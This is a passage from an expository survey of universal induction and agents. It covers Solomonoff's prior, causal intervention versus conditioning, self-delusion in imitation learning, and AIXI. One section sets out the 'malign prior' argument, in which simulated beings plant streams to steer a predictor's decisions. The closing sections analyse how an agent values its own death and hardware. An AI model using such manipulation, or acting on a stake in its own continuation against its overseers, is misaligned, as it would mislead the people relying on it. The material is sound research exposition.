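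The theorem does not fully support this picture. It gives a separate lower bound for each μ, and Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable measure with probability 1. Some simple measures also look nothing like a universe, and one of the simplest produces only 1s forever. To get a world that grows more complex over time, Müller assumes that μ is a typical simple measure, and most simple measures are not deterministic.

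The theory also has to account for other observers. Suppose a second location rule reads a growing record from Alice's world, and Alice calls its owner Bob. Her world gives probabilities for what she will see happen to Bob, while M gives the chances of what Bob will experience. Müller applies Solomonoff's theorem to Bob's record to prove that the two converge as the record grows. Early on, they may be very different. Müller expects them to differ if Bob's record is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with Bob's address in it, and calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie" in that case. The proof assumes that Bob's record keeps growing forever, so it does not cover death or forgetting.

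In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller restates the theory as two general postulates. The first is that an agent's current state, now called a self state, determines everything one can infer about its past or future. The second is that some universal method of induction gives the chances of the next state. The version with binary strings is now only one possible model, and Müller is working on another that allows states to lose information.

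Müller applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance and have false memories. Some cosmological theories imply that they greatly outnumber ordinary observers. Müller argues that we still should not expect to be one, because our next state depends only on our present state and not on how many copies of it exist.

Sienicki's review *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026) stresses that the strongest theorems apply only to the binary-string model. Human memory loses information, so the results do not automatically carry over to us. The review also describes a 2026 collaboration between Müller and Kelvin McQueen, who holds that an external physical world is fundamental. The two disagree about whether the formal model is coherent and whether it solves the problem of Boltzmann brains.

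### Valuing gliders and valuing the sight of them

Müller's theory is of little use to an agent that cares whether the distant glider exists. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. If the outcomes are streams, it has to assign the same number to the worlds with and without the glider, because both print 101010…. The function can assign more utility to seeing gliders, but not to more gliders existing. False images of gliders on a screen would have the same utility as real gliders if they produced the same percepts.

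To value the gliders themselves, an agent needs a utility function on histories of the world. Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* constructs one for an agent that lives in the Game of Life. At each step, the function counts the gliders in the region the agent can influence, and it sums these counts with less weight on later steps.

Kosoy then removes the assumption that the agent lives in the Game of Life. An infinite binary sequence can encode any way of filling the grid over time, whether or not the cells obey the rules. The new utility function gives higher values to sequences in which many cells obey the rules and many of those cells contain gliders. Kosoy calculates expected utility by weighting the sequences with Solomonoff's distribution M. Here M is applied to sequences that encode entire universes, rather than what an observer receives. The history of such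 a universe would include whatever the agent does.

Kosoy argues that the choice of encoding matters little, because another encoding changes the probabilities by at most a bounded factor. But that factor can be very large, as it can with the choice of universal machine. A commenter on the post asked why only a program's output should count. A program whose output begins at a very late step of some universe still has to compute all the earlier steps, including any gliders in them. Another commenter thought that recognising the gliders would be most of the work. In a universe with physics like ours, the Game of Life might exist only as software, and one would have to find its cells among the electrical states of a computer.

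Even a utility function on histories leaves the expected number of gliders partly undetermined. Suppose two programs print the same stream, one from a world with 10 gliders and the other from a world with 1,000. If the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the smaller number, the expected number is 257.5. If a different universal machine reverses the odds, it is 752.5. No percept can show which figure is better. Kosoy suggests in the discussion that perhaps only the product of utility and probability has meaning. Changing the machine would then amount to changing what the agent values. This view removes the conflict between the two figures, but it no longer treats the probabilities as beliefs about which world is real.

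### Programs that contain reasoners

Some short programs may simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that such beings could manipulate the forecasts of anyone who uses M. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops the argument with further examples.

The beings discover that their world has a short description, so programs that simulate it have considerable weight in M. They suspect that people in other worlds use M to make important decisions, and they work out what streams those people are likely to have seen. They write copies of these streams in places that a simple location rule would pick out. A program that simulates their world and reads one of the copies predicts every symbol so far correctly, so the data do not rule it out. When an important decision comes up, the beings write the symbols that will lead to the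 decision they want.

The beings' advantage is that they can write the stream where a short rule will find it. Nobody had done this for the ordinary camera, which took 400 bits to locate, whereas the beings' copy might take only 50. But the beings would copy many different streams, so the program needs more bits to pick out the right one. Suppose this takes 200 bits, and that the beings' laws and initial state take 100 bits, as before. The program then takes 350 bits, compared with 500 for the ordinary camera, and has 2^150 times the weight. If picking out the right stream takes 400 bits instead, the program takes 550 bits and has only 2^−50 times the weight. Which program has more weight therefore depends on the real figures, which nobody knows.

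Solomonoff's theorem limits how many errors the manipulators can cause. If the true source is deterministic and takes 500 bits to describe, M can give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 500 times, however many programs contain manipulators. But the manipulators would save their interference for the decisions that matter most, so a limited number of errors could still do damage.

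Critics object that the beings cannot observe which location rule applies to them and would never learn whether their efforts had worked. They would be guessing, and beings with sensible goals might not spend resources on that. Defenders answer that the beings can write in many places at once and ignore any location rule that reads something they cannot control.

Another objection is that M is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot run it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they can therefore influence M's users only if doing so takes less computing power than using M. A reply in the discussion is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. People also prove general theorems about M without being able to compute it, but that is much easier than working out which stream a particular user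 has seen and which symbol would change that user's decision. The malign prior argument is also weaker for predictors that penalise long running times, because programs containing such beings have to simulate a long history before they print anything useful.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) gives the argument some credence, though with many reservations, because M does not favour hypotheses in which something inside the world computes the forecasts. Any real predictor would be part of the world it predicts. Under a prior that did favour such hypotheses, a hypothesis could identify the ordinary camera as "the one whose record someone is trying to predict", which might take far fewer than 400 bits. A program can use the same description under M, but it needs bits to define what counts as trying to predict a record.

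## Why a forecast of the stream does not give the effect of a choice

If the stream contains only percepts, the formula for M's forecasts has no term for an action. If the stream also contains actions, the forecast can be conditioned on an action, but this treats the action as evidence about the world, which can give the wrong answer about the action's effect.

Suppose the lamp's switch now has two positions, on and off, and a timer beside it has a dial that reads "on" or "off" each evening, as unpredictably as a coin toss. A person, the presser, sets the switch every evening. Either the switch or the timer controls the lamp, but the wires run behind the wall, so nobody can see which.

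### No variable for the action

Suppose the stream records only whether the lamp is lit, and there are two hypotheses. Under "wired", the lamp copies the switch, which the presser sets by tossing a coin. Under "timer", the lamp copies the dial, and the presser sets the switch to match the dial on 99 per cent of evenings. Both hypotheses give every string of n evenings the probability 2^−n, and M's forecast of a lit lamp approaches 1/2 whichever hypothesis is true.

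An agent at the switch needs to know the probability of a lit lamp if it sets the switch to on and the probability if it sets it to off. These are 1 and 0 under "wired", and both are 1/2 under "timer". M gives only one probability, which is the average of either pair, and more data only makes its estimate of that average more accurate. M(x) takes only a string of percepts as input, so "the probability of a lit lamp if the switch is on" is undefined for M.

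The average also depends on the habits of whoever presses the switch. If the agent takes over a wired switch and always leaves it off, the lamp stays dark and the old forecast of 1/2 is wrong. M will learn the new pattern if a computable process produces it, but again it will learn only what happens when the agent behaves as it does.

Some programs in M simulate a switch and whatever presses it, but to move the simulated switch, one would have to find it and then decide what it means to edit the state of a deterministic world. A simpler remedy is to point a camera at the switch and the dial, so that the stream records them too.

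### Conditioning on the switch and setting it

Each evening's record now lists the dial, the switch and the lamp, in that order. A joint model J assigns a probability to each whole record, so we can divide J(dial, switch, lamp) by J(dial, switch) to forecast the lamp given the dial and the switch.

Give each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. Tonight the dial reads "off", and the agent sets the switch to on. Conditioning treats this setting like any other entry in the record:

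| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a setting against the dial | Product | Posterior after conditioning | Posterior after intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Timer | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The products sum to 0.255, so conditioning gives "wired" a probability of 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98. With the dial at "off", the lamp will be lit if "wired" is true and dark if "timer" is true, so conditioning forecasts a lit lamp with the same probability. If the agent had set the switch to agree with the dial, conditioning would have lowered the probability of "wired" to 0.25/0.745, or about 0.34.

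For a bystander watching the presser, 0.98 is correct. Someone who nearly always follows the dial rarely sets the switch against it, so a contrary setting is good evidence that the presser is tossing a coin, which happens only under the "wired" hypothesis. But tonight the agent chose the setting for reasons unconnected with the wiring. The hypotheses describe the presser's habits, and the agent's choice is not evidence about those habits. The probability of "wired" and the forecast of a lit lamp should therefore both stay at 0.5.

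The difference between conditioning and intervening can change a decision. If a lit lamp is worth 1 to the agent and getting up to reach the switch is worth −0.7, the expected gain is 0.28 by conditioning and −0.2 by intervening. One look at the lamp corrects the mistake here, since a dark lamp rules out "wired". Until the agent looks, the mistake grows, because each contrary setting multiplies the odds of "wired" by 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the lamp is in another room, three contrary settings raise the odds to 125,000 to 1 before the agent first sees the lamp.

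### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for setting a variable by hand, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) dates to 1995. It applies to a structural causal model, a list of equations that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) defines the operation do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. In a diagram of the model with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the operation deletes the arrows into X (*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, 2026).

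For the lamp, the equations are:

| Variable | Equation under "wired" | Equation under "timer" | After do(switch = on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | coin toss | coin toss | unchanged |
| Switch | coin toss | copies the dial, with 1 per cent errors | on |
| Lamp | copies the switch | copies the dial | unchanged |

The operation removes the only row in which the agent's setting had different probabilities under the two hypotheses, so the setting is no longer evidence for either one. The lamp's equation remains, which gives P(lit | dial off, do(switch = on)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Conditioning on switch = on instead gives 0.98.

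*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* places these two probabilities on the lower two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, seeing and doing. The top level, imagining, covers questions such as whether the lamp would have been lit last night if the presser had set the switch the other way.

According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an agent's action counts as an intervention only if the agent's own control signal fixes the variable, independently of the variable's usual causes and of the chance events behind it. An agent that let the dial determine its action would fail this condition, and its record would be no more informative than that of a presser who did the same.

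### Different wiring, same record

So far, the two hypotheses predict different records. On the rare evenings when the "timer" presser slips, the lamp agrees with the dial and not with the switch, so someone who watched for long enough could work out the wiring. Now suppose that the presser always follows the dial under both hypotheses. Every evening's record is then either "on, on, lit" or "off, off, dark", each with probability 1/2. After a million evenings the likelihoods are still equal, and the posterior for "wired" is still 0.5.

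Conditioning now gives no answer for a switch setting that differs from the dial. Both hypotheses assign that setting probability 0, so the forecast is 0 divided by 0. The do-operator still gives an answer under each hypothesis. With the dial at "off", do(switch = on) lights the lamp if "wired" is true and leaves it dark if "timer" is true. If the agent set the switch against the dial once and looked at the lamp, it would learn which hypothesis is true, which it could not tell from the million evenings.

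M gives every finite string a nonzero probability, so applying it to the whole record avoids the division by zero. Its forecast after a contrary setting comes from programs that reproduce the million regular evenings and then print an exception. Which of those programs are shortest depends on the universal machine, and the record contains no evidence about whether their forecasts match the wiring.

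Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If two models fit all the observations but make different predictions for a share d of the possible interventions, then for at least one of the candidate models, any learner's expected error rate on interventions is at least d/2 if that model is true. More observations do not lower this bound if the situations that would distinguish the models never occur. In the lamp example, the only informative experiment is setting the lamp against the dial, so d is 1 and the expected error rate is at least 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

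To remedy this, the researchers choose interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree, discard the candidates that the result contradicts, and stop when no allowed intervention can separate those left. They tested this on image classifiers, using pictures of three digits in which the ink colour varied with the digit's size. After training on 60,000 examples, ordinary networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers departed from the digits' shapes in 26 per cent of cases, the same rate as labels based on colour alone. It took an average of 13.6 edits per picture to establish what a network was responding to. The guarantee holds only if the truth is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a false conclusion, and twenty further random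 edits exposed only 69 per cent of these false conclusions.

Emadi measures how much information is missing from a record. If one of n variables is a coin toss, and each of the others copies either the toss or a variable that traces back to it, then all n always agree. There are n^(n−1) such arrangements, and they all produce the same record. With three variables there are nine, including both versions of the lamp, one in which the lamp copies the switch and the switch copies the dial, and one in which the lamp and the switch each copy the dial. Experiments can reveal the arrangement because setting a variable by hand changes only that variable and those that copy it, directly or indirectly.

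A short program can describe the record of such a system, whatever n is. Describing the effects of interventions takes roughly another 660 bits for a typical arrangement of 100 variables. In a different construction with 101 variables, the record lacks about 2,500 bits of information about these effects. Fifty well-chosen interventions are enough to recover this information if each reveals the exact resulting distribution. If the arrangement is random, a learner that only observes has at most a 2^−2500 chance of getting all the answers right. M is a mixture over semimeasures, so all of these arrangements are a single hypothesis in it, like the worlds with and without the distant glider.

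### Learning from one's own actions

A sequence model, such as a large language model, learns from recorded sequences to predict the next symbol. It can serve as an agent by outputting, at each step, the action it predicts an expert would take. But it can then mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about facts that the expert knew and it does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

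In the smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model has to act, it picks each box with probability 1/2, which is reasonable. Whichever box it picks, it then conditions on that pick and forecasts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

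If θ stands for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two methods differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken action a if θ were true. Leaving this factor out is correct when the model chose the action without knowing θ. If the record includes θ, the two methods agree, because the action adds no information about θ.

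The right update also depends on what causes what. Suppose an assistant puts the prize in whichever box the agent points to. The expert's records would look the same as before, but now the agent's choice determines where the prize is, and a confident forecast is correct. A joint distribution over boxes and contents does not distinguish the two situations.

Repeated choices can make the error persist. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is the best arm by 3, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. But conditioning on the pull treats it as the expert's choice, which multiplies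 the same odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in arm 3 even though it lost.

In the three published runs of twenty rounds with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm twice. In the three runs with intervening, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one. These six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic holds for every pull.

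More records of the expert do not help, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Ortega and colleagues proposed training in which the model acts and the expert then says what the right action would have been. This requires the expert to be available during training. They noted that learning from recorded demonstrations alone would require assumptions about what the expert knew, but left open how to do it. Ortega later built the rule that actions are not evidence into a universal mixture over whole histories (*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, 2026).

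### Evidence since 2021

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows when the error corrects itself. It uses a similar five-armed problem, in which the learner is told after each pull whether the arm was right, and varies how often this feedback is false and how often the expert errs. Learners trained only on the expert's records either matched the expert in the long run or stayed stuck on their first, random choice, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. A slight change in the error rates could switch them from one outcome to the other. Learners that treated their own past actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

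The same odds calculation explains the tipping. If the expert is right 60 per cent of the time and the feedback is false one time in twenty, a negative report divides the odds by 19 while the pull multiplies them by only 6, so the learner eventually tries another action. If the feedback is false one time in four, a negative report divides the odds by only 3, and the learner keeps repeating the failed action. A less reliable expert reduces this risk, because each pull then multiplies the odds by less. Engineers had already seen learned driving systems repeat their last steering or braking action, and Swamy and colleagues connect this repetition to the same mistake.

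The correction also works in tasks with continuous movement. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) used a simulated spacecraft whose controls for the left and right engines might be swapped. A plain imitator tried to infer the arrangement from the expert's behaviour and failed when it had to fly alone. An imitator that relied on how the craft moved appeared to learn the arrangement, and then acted as the expert would.

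*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests a fix that needs no expert, which is to train the model further on records of its own actions. In the paper's padlock game, a player flips 15 switches to match a code. Ten digits of the code never change and five are new in each game, but the experts in the training records always know all fifteen. After retraining, a measure of the gap between the model's forecast that the lock had opened and the true probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code rose only from 16 to 17 per cent. Retraining therefore corrected the model's forecast of what its moves achieved without much improving the moves.

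Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about future actions. A player picks three cards in a row, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time, and anything else loses. In records of players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only 1/4 of the time, since two more diamonds must follow, so only a third of the winners began with a diamond. A model that imitates winners therefore opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would always pick two more diamonds after a first one. Its forecast of what follows a first diamond fits the recorded players but not the model itself. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games removes this error in the limit.

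Evidence from large language models is suggestive but indirect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and planted mistakes in the earlier answers attributed to the model. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected. Many wrong totals are good evidence of a careless author, so conditioning on them would produce this drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they did not compare conditioning with intervening.

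*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined language-model agents in a simulated household. Just after acting, the agents held a strong, mistaken belief about the result, and the next observation barely changed it. This was also true of agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though they learn from the results of their own actions. The study selected 100 cases in which the agent ignored an observation, so it does not show how common the problem is.

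### Environment, agent and joint process

The lamp and prize examples both use a model of one thing to answer a question about another. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that a model of an interaction can describe. The environment channel gives percepts for any actions it receives, and the agent channel gives actions for any percepts it receives. The joint process takes no input and produces the whole history of actions and percepts.

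For each of these, they ask what a perfect predictor would have to remember about the past. Two histories can share a state if they lead to the same predictions, but which predictions matter depends on what the model describes:

| What the model describes | Two histories share a state if they give equal probabilities to | States in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Environment channel | future percepts, for every possible sequence of future actions | infinitely many |
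| Agent channel | future actions, for every possible sequence of future percepts | 3 |
| Joint process | the future actions and percepts that this agent and environment will produce together | 5 |

In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The action "reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent receives a reading of the bit, which is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.1.

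Each reading of 1 during a run of holds multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 9. Starting from even odds, one reading of 1 gives 9 to 1, two give 81 to 1 and three give 729 to 1. If the agent holds again, the next reading will be 1 with probability 0.820 after one such reading, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three. These probabilities rise toward 0.9 but never reach it, so each additional reading requires a new state. A model of the environment channel must cover any number of holds, so it needs infinitely many states.

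Now connect this environment to a simple controller. It resets the bit, then holds once. If the reading after this hold is 1, it holds a second time before resetting again, and otherwise it resets at once. The controller has three modes, one for each step of this routine. The joint process has five states:

| Next action | Probability that the hidden bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
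|---|---|---|
| Reset | irrelevant, since the reset erases it | 0.50 |
| First hold | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A five-state machine thus predicts everything that happens between this controller and this environment as well as any predictor could. But it has no state for a third hold in a row, because the controller never makes one. An agent therefore could not use this model to find out whether a third hold would be useful.

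Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment, which gives outputs only for actions that the controller might take. Any other action makes it return a failure symbol from then on. In the example, it has six states, the five above and one for failure. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model completely. The joint model does not in general determine the unrestricted environment channel. The records of the presser who never departs from the dial leave the same kind of gap, since a restricted model built from them would return the failure symbol for any contrary setting.

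The gap would not exist if the controller chose between reset and hold by tossing a coin at every step. Every finite run of holds would then occur eventually. The joint process would need infinitely many states too, and its probabilities would determine the environment's response to any finite sequence of actions.

That works because the coin is independent of the hidden bit. The restricted model forecasts by conditioning, which means dividing joint probabilities. This gives the environment's true response only if nothing hidden affects both the agent's actions and the percepts. The expert with the two boxes opens each one half the time, so the records contain both actions, but conditioning still forecasts a prize in whichever box the agent opens.

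## Treating actions as a separate input

A model fitted to one agent's behaviour can leave out, or get wrong, how the environment would respond to other actions. Hutter's theory of agents models those responses directly. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts, whereas a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that prints the stream. Because the actions are an input to the program, no hypothesis gives them a probability.

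### Programs that read actions

Either the switch or the timer controls the lamp. The "wired" program reads the switch setting and prints "lit" if the switch is on. The "timer" program also reads the setting, but ignores it and copies the timer's dial. Neither program includes the presser's habits, so a switch setting that disagrees with the dial is no longer evidence for "wired".

Like M, the environment mixture can be written as a sum over programs as well as a weighted average:

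ξ(e‖a) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p that, given the actions a, print output beginning with e.

The weighted average covers all lower semicomputable environments, with weights such as 2^−K(ν). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, though their values may differ. We update the weights by Bayes' rule. The actions determine which predictions we test, but they contribute no factor of their own to the update.

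Every environment in the mixture must be chronological, meaning that a percept may not depend on later actions. A lamp that is lit tonight exactly when the agent will press its switch tomorrow would break this rule. An agent that saw the lamp lit could decide not to press the switch, and the model would give the resulting history probability 0. Hutter's machines enforce the rule by requiring a program to print the percept for step t before it can read the action for step t + 1.

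As the lamp example showed, ξ is not a distribution over histories. Over n steps with two possible actions, its values can add up to 2^n, because each of the 2^n action sequences has its own distribution over percepts. Such an object is called a "conditional semimeasure", but Leike and Hutter warn that the name is misleading because the object is not a conditional probability derived from a joint distribution. Combining ξ with any policy gives a joint distribution, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that the choice of policy is arbitrary, so ξ contains no information about what the agent will do.

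### How AIXI chooses

Hutter first defines the best agent for an environment whose probabilities μ are known, then replaces μ with ξ. The result is AIXI. If the agent's lifetime is m steps and rₜ is the reward included in the percept eₜ, its action at step t is the aₜ that maximises

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ‖a₁…aₘ).

Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent has perceived by then. Evaluation starts at the last step and works backwards.

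Suppose an agent has two evenings left in a dark room with an untested switch and a supply of candles. Each evening, it can press the switch or light a candle, but not both. There are two possible environments, each with weight 1/2. In one, pressing the switch lights a lamp for the evening, and in the other, the switch is disconnected. An evening with the lamp has reward 1, an evening with a candle has reward 0.6, and a dark evening has reward 0.

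| First action | First percept | Probability | Best second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | lamp lit | 1/2 | press | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Press | dark | 1/2 | candle | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Candle | candlelight | 1 | candle | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

Pressing first has an expected total of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.3, so the agent presses. With only one evening left, it would light a candle, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Pressing first is worthwhile because its result improves the second choice. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore.

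AIXI uses all programs instead of two, so nobody can compute its choices exactly. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which uses only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. It needs on the order of t · 2^l steps for each action. When l is 1,000, that is more than 10^300 steps.

### Actions the agent has never taken

The main gain is that ξ forecasts what follows any action after any history. Conditioning gave no forecast for a switch setting that the presser never used, but each program in ξ specifies what happens after any setting it might read.

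If a short program explains the effects of both tried and untried actions, evidence from the tried actions also helps forecast the effects of the untried ones. For example, an agent that has found working switches in a hundred rooms can forecast a good deal about the switch in the next room. But if two environments differ only in their response to an untried action, their relative weights stay the same as in the prior.

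The convergence theorem also carries over, in a restricted form. If the true environment μ is computable, ξ dominates it for every sequence of actions. So as long as the percepts never stop, the forecasts of the next percept converge to the true probabilities along the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. The actions don't have to be computable, because no hypothesis has to predict them. This matters for AIXI, whose choices are incomputable. A world can react to AIXI's actions in any computable way and still be in the hypothesis class, but a world that computes AIXI's forecasts is outside it.

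The restriction to the actions actually taken matters because AIXI's prior affects its actions, which in turn affect the data it receives. A Solomonoff predictor receives the same data whatever its prior, as long as its forecasts don't influence the stream. Leike and Hutter use the effect of AIXI's prior on its data to show that a bad choice of universal machine can permanently harm AIXI's performance.

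The main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as always lighting a candle. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior gives this punishing environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment.

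Suppose the agent in the dark room has this prior and a very long lifetime. Under the ordinary mixture, pressing the switch once and then doing whatever works better has an average reward of about 0.8 per evening, halfway between 1 and 0.6. Under the dogmatic prior, the average falls to 0.8/11, or about 0.07, so the agent lights a candle instead, for an average of 0.6. Both parts of the prior give the same probability to what happens on each candlelit evening, so the odds remain 10 to 1. The agent forecasts each evening correctly but never finds out whether the lamp works, because it never presses the switch.

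The machine behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs after reading about four extra bits. For a Solomonoff predictor on a deterministic stream, four extra bits add at most four steps on which the correct symbol gets a probability of 1/2 or less. But the same change can keep AIXI from ever using the lamp. In a task that rewards predicting each bit correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

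Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so the percepts have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, and every policy counts as optimal. This machine is less natural, because all its programs are longer than m bits and each lifetime needs a different machine.

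In 2003, Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He supported this partly by showing that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy has this property. Where a rival first chooses differently from a given policy, some computable environment rewards the policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its performance depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

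Adding exploration helps, but it creates dangers of its own. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever universal machine it uses. To do so, it must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent can meet it by falling into an inescapable trap where all actions are equally bad.

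### The boundary between agent and world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment, identifies a common assumption in models like AIXI that the agent is cleanly separated from the world and can act on it from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to affect them in any other way.

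The formula builds this separation in. A maximum over actions represents the agent's choice at every future step, so the formula assumes that the agent will still exist and will still choose well. The agent's actions affect the world only as symbols on the input tape, and these symbols are always the ones the agent chose. The world affects the agent only through percepts.

Critics call this arrangement Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that interact. They often illustrate the problem with an anvil. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot that has never been damaged, and the robot drops an anvil on the computer to see what happens. They argue that AIXI would have little reason to expect its experience to end. A program that stops when the anvil lands has to specify when to stop. If this takes 20 more bits than continuing to print percepts,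 the program that stops has about a millionth of the weight of the one that continues. If both programs agree until the anvil lands, nothing the robot perceives before then changes this ratio.

AIXI can represent its own death, contrary to what some critics say, if death means an end to the percepts, because the class contains programs that stop printing. A related objection about hardware is harder to answer. A program in the mixture can describe the robot's computer in detail, including what an anvil would do to it, but it cannot make AIXI's later choices depend on that computer, because the maxima in the formula determine those choices. AIXI would therefore have no direct reason to protect its memory chips from cosmic rays or replace them with better ones.

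Specialists who defend AIXI reply that the end of all observations is essentially the same as seeing "black" forever with a fixed, low reward. Many computable environments behave like that, so AIXI already considers them. It may drop the anvil before it learns that this is a bad idea, but so may any learner, including a child. Knowing its own algorithm would not give AIXI the missing experience. Engineers could give low rewards for risky behaviour early on, much as parents teach children. On this view, AIXI's lack of a guarantee of finding the best policy in every environment is even an advantage, because such a guarantee would require more dangerous experiments.

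The specialists answer the objection about hardware in a similar way. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, a damaged circuit makes the robot move its left arm whenever AIXI chooses to move the right. This is another environment, in which the action "right" moves the left arm. If a program can compute the change, the environment is in AIXI's class, and AIXI can learn the change from its observations. Otherwise, no computable agent could fully understand it either.

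The comparison with children is less reassuring than it sounds, because human caution may depend partly on a built-in penalty for damage. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know that they have bodies. Engineers could give AIXI a similar penalty by lowering the reward whenever sensors detect strain or heat, and AIXI could learn to avoid the signal before it had any model of its cause. This would not protect the robot from damage that comes without warning, such as an anvil destroying the computer, although experience with lighter objects might be enough to teach AIXI to avoid anvils.

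### Death as missing probability

The specialists' reply leaves open what reward AIXI should expect after its death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) derive an answer from the amount by which a semimeasure's probabilities fall short of 1. They define death at step t as receiving no percept at that step. The agent's policy needs a percept to produce another action, so the interaction ends. If an environment gives all possible next percepts a total probability of 0.9, the chance of death is 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter's doubts about interpreting the missing probability in this way apply here too, but the interpretation has exact consequences.

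Death has the same value as a state in which the reward is 0 forever. To prove this, Martin and colleagues replace the missing probability with a special "death percept" that repeats forever and has reward 0. This adds only zeros to the expected reward, so every policy keeps its value. The reward of 0 for dying follows from leaving the missing futures out of the sum, so no one has to program it into the agent.

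The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose an agent with ten steps left knows that staying on a cliff has reward 0.6 per step and that jumping off means certain death. Staying is worth 6 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −4 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. If the environment never lost probability, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave the best choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. If no rewards are negative and some action has positive value, it avoids such actions.

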